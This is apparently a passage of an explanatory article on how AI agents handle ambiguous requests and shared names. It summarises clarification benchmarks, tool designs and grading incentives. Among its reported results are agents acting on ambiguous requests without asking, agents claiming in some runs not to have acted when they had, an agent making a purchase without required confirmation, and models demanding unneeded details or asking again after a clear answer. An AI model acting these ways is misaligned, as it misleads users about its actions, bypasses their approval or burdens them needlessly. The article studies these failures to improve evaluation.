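In the ambiguous pairs, it is unclear which action the user wants. For example, a request to "finalize" an email draft could mean saving it or sending it. The boarding-pass task is therefore closer to the case of the two Alexes. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a model handled both versions correctly, and the averages are calculated from the published scores.

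| Model | Missing detail (39 pairs) | Ambiguous action (30 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1 | 53.3 |
| Average of 17 models | 51.0 | 38.9 |

Most failures came from models acting too readily. Across all eight categories in the benchmark, models did the clear task correctly 80.6% of the time but held back correctly 59.1% of the time. One request, "Find the email from about Noah Patel's birth details", was missing the sender. Several emails matched, and Gemini 3 Flash forwarded one and saved a medical record without asking.

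The cost rule implies that an agent should hold back more readily when a mistake would be permanent. But these models refused or asked about equally often in tasks that would have changed something (63%) and tasks that required only a report (62%). In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed it hadn't, which would leave a user with no reason to check.

Claude Opus 4.7 also made the opposite mistake of asking for information it didn't need. In one clear task, the user had supplied the order number, but the model demanded the customer's account number as well.

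### One wrong choice early in a long search

Ambiguity may appear only after an agent has started work. Suppose it has to identify a film from a description, then find the director, then find out where the director studied. If two films fit the description and the agent picks the wrong one, the answer will be wrong even if every later step is correct.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a benchmark built around such chains. Its 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese, contain 463 points where the agent should ask the user. A simulated user supplies a clue if the agent asks a relevant question.

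| Type of ambiguity | Points | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 176 | Several things fit the description |
| Factual inaccuracy | 125 | The description contains an error |
| Version | 109 | The answer depends on the date or edition |
| Criteria | 53 | The standard for judging or ranking is unstated |

Models generally detected factual errors more easily than entity ambiguity. Tao and colleagues suggest that a false detail tends to clash with the search results, which alerts the model. A second film that fits the description doesn't contradict anything, so the first one looks like the answer. Alex Moreau's contact record wouldn't contradict anything either.

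Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored highest, with 43.1% of final answers correct, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (40.8%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (39.8%). When Tao and colleagues removed the ambiguity from the questions, Doubao scored 71.4% and Gemini 81.0%. When they removed the search tool instead, Doubao fell to 2.4% and Gemini to 19.9%. Most of these questions need both a search and help from the user.

At the ambiguous points, models succeeded 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked, 56.5% when they guessed with little searching, and 51.9% when they searched repeatedly and then guessed. If success at each point were independent, a chain with three such points would succeed about 81% of the time if the model searched and then asked at each one, and about 18% if it guessed with little searching.

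The researchers conclude that repeated searching often means a model has found several candidates and is unsure which is right, but hasn't asked the user. That is plausible, but the models chose when to search and when to ask, so they may have searched longest at the hardest points. This could explain the small gap between the two kinds of guessing, but the gap between guessing and asking is much harder to explain this way.

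A warning about possible ambiguity raised the average score for detecting it from 45.3 to 64.9, but correct final answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. With the warning, Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions but gave slightly fewer correct answers.

### Tools that expose namesakes

Several changes to the tools would make it harder to send the contract to the wrong Alex.

| Design | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
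|---|---|---|
| The search returns every match, with details such as employer | A hidden second Alex | The model takes the first one anyway |
| The email tool accepts only the ID numbers of saved contacts | An invented address | The model supplies the other Alex's valid ID |
| The search requires a second fact, such as a street | Opening a namesake's record | The user doesn't know the fact |
| The email program demands confirmation | Sending without the user's approval | The user approves without reading |
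| The email waits in an outbox for ten minutes | Immediate, permanent harm | Nobody notices in time |

Unique IDs help most when an agent invents an identifier, because a made-up ID will usually match nothing. But they can also block legitimate work. In an AgentAbstain task, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 entered a reservation code where the tool expected a traveller's ID, got an error and gave up. Claude Opus 4.7 looked up the reservation first and finished the task.

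For customer accounts, a search that returns every match also exposes other people's records to the agent. Zhao and colleagues used the altered tau-bench to test a lookup that asks for the customer's street and returns an account only if the street matches. Agents then completed nearly as many tasks as when only one customer had the name. The simulated customers were truthful and knew their own street, and many real callers would know theirs too. A user rarely knows the street where Alex lives, so the employer would be a better check for a contact list.

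Confirmation works best just before the irreversible step. *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, a repost of the agent's instructions, requires it to ask for final confirmation before actions such as sending a message or moving a file, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart. The model may still fail to follow these instructions. NZ Herald reported that Operator bought eggs without requesting the required confirmation. The model couldn't have skipped confirmation if the shop's payment tool had required the user's approval to run.

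The wording of a confirmation question matters as well. If an agent has picked Alex Moreau and asks "Send the contract to Alex?", a user who means Alex Chen will say yes. Asking "Send the contract to Alex Moreau at the supplier?" gives the user a chance to catch the mistake.

### Finishing the job without interruptions

People give long tasks to agents partly so they can do something else. In Anthropic's data on its programming agent Claude Code, reposted by CFA UK, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in over 40%, but they also interrupted it more often. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These figures don't show whether its questions were necessary, or how often it should have asked and didn't.

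Relying on the user to interrupt an agent's mistakes is a particular problem when people share a name. A programmer may notice that an agent is editing the wrong part of a program, because the work takes time and looks odd. The user has less chance to catch an email to the wrong Alex, because it looks normal and takes only a second to send.

An agent should usually look for more evidence first, since that doesn't interrupt anyone. The contract may name Alex Moreau as a signatory, or the user may have written to Alex Chen about it that morning. *Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with company records, includes a deal that two sales systems list with different amounts. The records contain evidence of which system the company relies on, so asking the user would waste their time. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, the agent has to ask or find an action it can reverse.

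Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, examined when a question is most useful to an agent. They removed a detail from each task, then supplied it at a fixed point in the agent's work. The table shows the percentage of tasks in one of their three benchmarks that an agent completed in at least one of three attempts. "Goal" means the desired result was unclear, and "input" means the data source was unspecified.

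| When the detail arrived | Goal | Input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 57 |
| After 10% of the work | 78 | 46 |
| After 30% | 50 | 36 |
| After 50% | 44 | 36 |
| After 70% | 39 | 32 |
| After 90% | 39 | 25 |
| Never | 40 | 33 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that details about inputs keep their value until about halfway through a task, but on this benchmark most of the gain was gone by 30%. They also write that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but on a set of programming tasks, supplying a missing constraint still helped after 90% of the work was done. The groups were small, so the safest conclusion is that early answers help most.

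None of these missing details was a shared name, but the researchers' explanation applies to one. They propose a limit on the value V of an answer that arrives at time t:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing detail. If the agent has taken 20 actions and five depended on which Alex the user meant, the answer can be worth at most 75% of what it was worth at the start. The formula gives every action equal weight, so it badly understates the importance of sending the email. If only the sending step depends on who the recipient is, the agent can prepare the contract first and ask just before sending it. If a colleague and a supplier would get different terms, the agent should ask before drafting.

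If an agent waits until midway through a task to ask a question, the user may no longer be there to answer. An agent could reduce this risk by looking up every name in the request at the start and putting all its questions in one message. But in 100 sessions per model on office tasks with missing information, GPT-5.2 asked something in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average about halfway through the work. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better.

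If nobody is available, the agent can prepare the email to Alex Moreau, leave it unsent and carry on with the rest of the task. This works only if the agent also reports what it assumed, because a user who doesn't know there was a second Alex has no reason to undo the agent's choice. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier models a way to undo their actions, the more cautious ones became more willing to act. Twelve of the 13 sometimes acted even though the search had counted a second match, and 11 of those 12 mentioned the other record to the user in at most half of such runs.

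## Testing whether a model asks at the right time

A test can reward guessing even when its designers want models to ask. Suppose a test has 100 clear questions and 100 ambiguous ones that could be about either Clay Matthews, the father or the son. For each ambiguous question, the designers have secretly chosen which man the user means, picking the father half the time and the son half the time. The model always answers correctly once it knows which man is meant. The table shows the model's total score under three ways of grading.

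| What the model does | Only the intended man counts, no follow-up | Either man counts, no follow-up | A simulated user replies, each question costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 150 | 200 | 150 |
| Asks only about the ambiguous half | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| Always asks | 0 | 0 | 180 |

A clarifying question gets no credit in the first two columns because the test ends before the user can reply. A model can get full marks in the second column without mentioning that there are two men. Tao and colleagues criticise AmbigQA and similar tests for measuring whether a system finds the valid answers but not how it resolves the ambiguity with a user.

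Letting the user reply reverses the ranking. Asking about the ambiguous half then scores higher than guessing, as long as the penalty for a question is below 0.5. The result also depends on the even split, since guessing would score higher if nearly all the users meant the son.

Lucky guesses also inflate the scores of agents. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer while receiving images from the user's point of view. One model, Terra, ended up with the right item in 23 of 28 runs. In 20 of those 23, it picked the item while at least two items were still plausible, and the user had answered a question first in only one.

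### Does right-or-wrong grading teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common scoring methods reward guessing. They compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that always guesses scores higher on such a test than an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Developers choose and tune models by these scores, so the habit of guessing survives training.

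*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the updated version in *Nature*, opens with an example in which three popular assistants were asked what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong expansion, and none said it didn't know or asked for more context. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for asking for clarification.

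Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the prompt. If a wrong answer loses L points, that is equivalent to giving an abstention a reward of

t = L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3, t is 0.75, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues tried this with a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, which would lower its standing on an ordinary leaderboard. Under a stated rule equivalent to losing one point per error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

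This remedy only partly solves the problem with namesakes. If an abstention earns 0.75 points in the Clay Matthews test, a model that abstains on the ambiguous half scores 175, while one that guesses scores 150. But "I don't know" earns as much as "Do you mean the father or the son?", although only the question helps the user.

*KARL* (2026) found that training a model with rewards only for right answers eliminated abstention. But a scheme that gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer made models abstain too much early in training, and they didn't recover. Rewarding clarifying questions could presumably make models ask too often in the same way.

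Incentives are only part of the explanation. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them experimentally. A model that has never learned of the elder Clay Matthews would answer about his son however it was graded.

Models may not follow a stated rule either. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Yet raising the required certainty from 50% to 90%, which should have made them more cautious, changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored worse than a model that never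 answered. Frequent abstaining or asking is therefore weak evidence that a model is weighing the stakes.

### CLAMBER and ClarifyMT-Bench

*CLAMBER*, from 2024, was an early attempt to test many kinds of ambiguity together. Five language experts checked its items, which fall into eight categories and include both clear and ambiguous questions. Names shared by several entities come from the AmbER sets, but they are in the same category as ordinary words with several meanings, so there is no separate score for shared names. The models tested, including Llama 2 and ChatGPT, are long obsolete. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped them only slightly, and seemed to make the smaller ones overconfident. *CLAMBER* also doesn't include user replies, so it can't test whether asking a question leads to a better answer.

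*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds user replies to the test. It contains 1,020 unclear requests, either written or collected, and continues each with six types of simulated user, which gives 6,120 dialogues. One type answers precisely and one refuses to clarify. The other four give replies that are vague, off-topic, self-contradictory or factually wrong. At each turn the model must choose between asking and answering. It should normally answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and ask again after the other four types of reply.

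Luo and colleagues conclude that models ask too little and that this gets worse as dialogues lengthen. The average score across the ten models falls from 76.6% on the first turn to 54.0% on the second and 49.2% on the third. But much of that fall seems to come from the scoring. Every model's second-turn score is within a point of its first-turn score multiplied by its accuracy on the second decision alone, so a dialogue appears to count as correct at the second turn only if both decisions were right. A score calculated this way would fall even if the model did equally well on every turn.

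The table, calculated from the published results, separates the decisions. It shows how often each model made the right choice.

| Model | First turn (ask) | After an unhelpful reply (ask again) | After a precise reply (answer) | After a refusal (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.7% | 80.7% | 69.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 92.8% | 48.7% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.1% | 94.1% | 36.8% | 35.6% |
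| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.4% | 44.5% | 96.6% | 72.9% |
| Average of ten models | 76.6% | 78.2% | 65.8% | 44.4% |

On average, models were about as likely to ask after an unhelpful reply as at the start. Their more common mistake on the second turn was to keep asking after the user had answered precisely or refused. Qwen2.5 7B does fit the researchers' description, since it asked far less after the first turn. Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, also appears to have stopped asking early, based on its third-turn scores.

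When it was unclear which entity a request meant, models asked a clarifying question on the first turn about 60% of the time on average. They asked less often only when the scope of the request was unclear. The unclear-entity category has just 85 requests, though, and its published example, "Who is the real Spider-Man?", isn't a typical case of two people with the same name.

Every opening request in *ClarifyMT-Bench* is ambiguous, so a model that always asked would get full marks on the first turn. It would also get about 67% of the second decisions right, close to the ten models' average of 70.5%.

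### Scoring the whole conversation

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, introduce RegretBench, which works much like the last column of the Clay Matthews table. The simulated user has one hidden meaning in mind. The model talks freely for up to five questions, then answers, and its reward is

reward = success − cost − penalties

The model's reward starts with a success score of 1 if it settles on the right meaning and 0 if not. The reward is then reduced according to how much text the model produces, with penalties for faults such as asking about something that doesn't distinguish the candidates. The "regret" is the gap between this reward and that of a planning program that is given the possible meanings and the facts that separate them.

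| Model | Right meaning | Questions per conversation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.4% | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 |

Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 found the right meaning equally often, but Scout asked almost twice as many questions. A penalty based on length is a crude measure of the burden on users. GPT-5 mini asked about as many questions as GPT-4.1, but its penalty was 62% higher.

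RegretBench leaves out the hardest namesakes. Ta and colleagues kept "What did Bernoulli discover?", since several scientists have that surname, but dropped "What was the profession of Edward Andrews?" because nothing in the question hints at a second person. They also dropped "What is Neymar known for?" because one Neymar is far better known than any other. These choices are reasonable for a general test of clarification, but a model is most likely to overlook an obscure person with a famous name, and questions about names with one dominant bearer would show whether a model asks needlessly.

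### Building a test for namesakes

A sound test needs several versions of each question, so that a model can't do well by always asking or always answering. *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026) describes a convenient way to produce them, which is to write a fully specified question first and then remove details. For Clay Matthews, the set might be:

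| Question | Best response |
|---|---|
| How many sacks did Clay Matthews make? | Ask which one |
| How many sacks did Clay Matthews III make? | Answer |
| How many sacks did the linebacker Clay Matthews make in the NFL? | Ask which one |
| Which sport did Clay Matthews play? | Answer |

The third question adds a detail that doesn't help, because both men were linebackers in the NFL. It detects models that treat any longer question as clear. The fourth detects models that ask whenever they recognise a shared name. The test can then give a model credit only if it handles every question in a set correctly. Liu and colleagues score their paired agent tasks this way, and acting at random gets at most 25% of pairs right.

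The test should include names shared by two people who are about equally famous, names where one person is much better known, and names shared by two obscure people. Each question should run once for each person the user could mean, so that a model that always guesses the more famous one fails when the user means the other. An unweighted average of these runs shows how well the model handles each person, while weighting them by how often real users mean each one shows how well it serves users overall. For names where one person is much better known, the test should also accept an answer that states which person it assumed.

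The results should distinguish between a model that fails to ask because the question's wording gives no hint of ambiguity and one that fails because it doesn't know about both people. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates visibly incomplete questions, such as "Who won?", from those that are ambiguous only to someone who knows the candidates. Most questions about people who share a name belong to the second group. To rule out missing knowledge, testers can check beforehand whether a model recognises both people, or give it documents about both.

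Under-asking and over-asking need separate rates, because models that behave very differently can get the same total score. Suppose a model asks about 75% of the ambiguous questions and 50% of the clear ones, close to the rates at which GPT-4.1 called them ambiguous in Su and Cardie's study. It would score 175 in the Clay Matthews test with a simulated user. A model that never asked needlessly but failed to ask about 37.5% of the ambiguous questions would also score 175. A model that always asked would score 180, so a penalty of 0.1 each time a model asks is too low to discourage needless asking.

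Testers can check whether a question separates the candidates by reusing the training method that simulates one user for each possible answer. If two candidates are both football players, "Do you mean the football player?" fails because both simulated users would say yes. This method tests the question more directly than asking a judge whether it sounds helpful.

The last check is whether the model uses the reply to give the total for whichever man the user names. If it answers the fully specified question correctly but fails when the same information comes in a reply, the fault is in following the conversation. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies answering after clarification as the remaining bottleneck in multi-turn conversations. For longer answers, a measure such as D-FActScore can check for facts about the other man.

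### Simulated users are too helpful

Most of these tests use language models to simulate the user, which makes the agent's task too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

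A simulated customer often opens with a full name, email address and order number, while a real one might ask for help with "a return under Sarah". Those details remove the ambiguity of a shared name before the agent can notice it. Real customers also wrote short messages in 29% of turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o.

Models score lower when simulated users are more difficult. In RegretBench, Qwen 3.5 Flash found the right meaning in 71.1% of conversations with cooperative users. With users who sometimes contradicted themselves, it found the right meaning in 67.1% and needed more than twice as many questions. But difficult simulated users aren't necessarily realistic. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to make it more like their participants, some of its habits became more human, but it resembled the participants less overall. They recommend using simulators for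 broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check whether the agents rank the same.

### Judges, labels and familiar names

Model judges are more reliable on narrow questions than on broad ones. Moon's main grader decided whether a reply was correct, wrong or an abstention, and agreed with checked labels on 97% of a random sample, compared with 84% for a word-matching program. But when Luo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the quality of clarifying questions from 0 to 5, its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.66. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated conversations more favourably than the participants did. A namesake test should therefore ask the judge which person an answer is about rather than how good the conversation was.

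Automatic checks can also miss what users care about. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the official scoring marked some conversations as failures, but people considered 70.6% of those successful. Some of these people may have been wrong, since a customer can't see every change in a company's records. A user who gets a fluent answer about the wrong Clay Matthews might also call it a success.

People also disagree about the labels. When two annotators for *ClarifyMT-Bench* judged whether to keep each item in a sample, they agreed on 86% of the items, but their kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.60. For namesakes, testers can avoid some of this disagreement by starting from a list of known bearers of a name and recording whether the answer differs between them. Annotators must still judge whether one bearer is dominant enough to make a question unnecessary, so testers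 could publish the share who would ask instead of forcing a single label.

Finally, a model may have seen the test names in training. Wikipedia's disambiguation pages and the older datasets are public, so a model could learn to ask about "Clay Matthews" without learning to recognise other shared names. Overlap doesn't always change the result, though. When Moon removed 86 questions that overlapped with the models' published training data, the main conclusions stayed the same. To reduce overlap, a test can add invented people, such as two colleagues with the same name in a made-up staff directory. But invented people aren't famous, so testing whether a model favours celebrities still requires real names, preferably including those of people who became known only recently.
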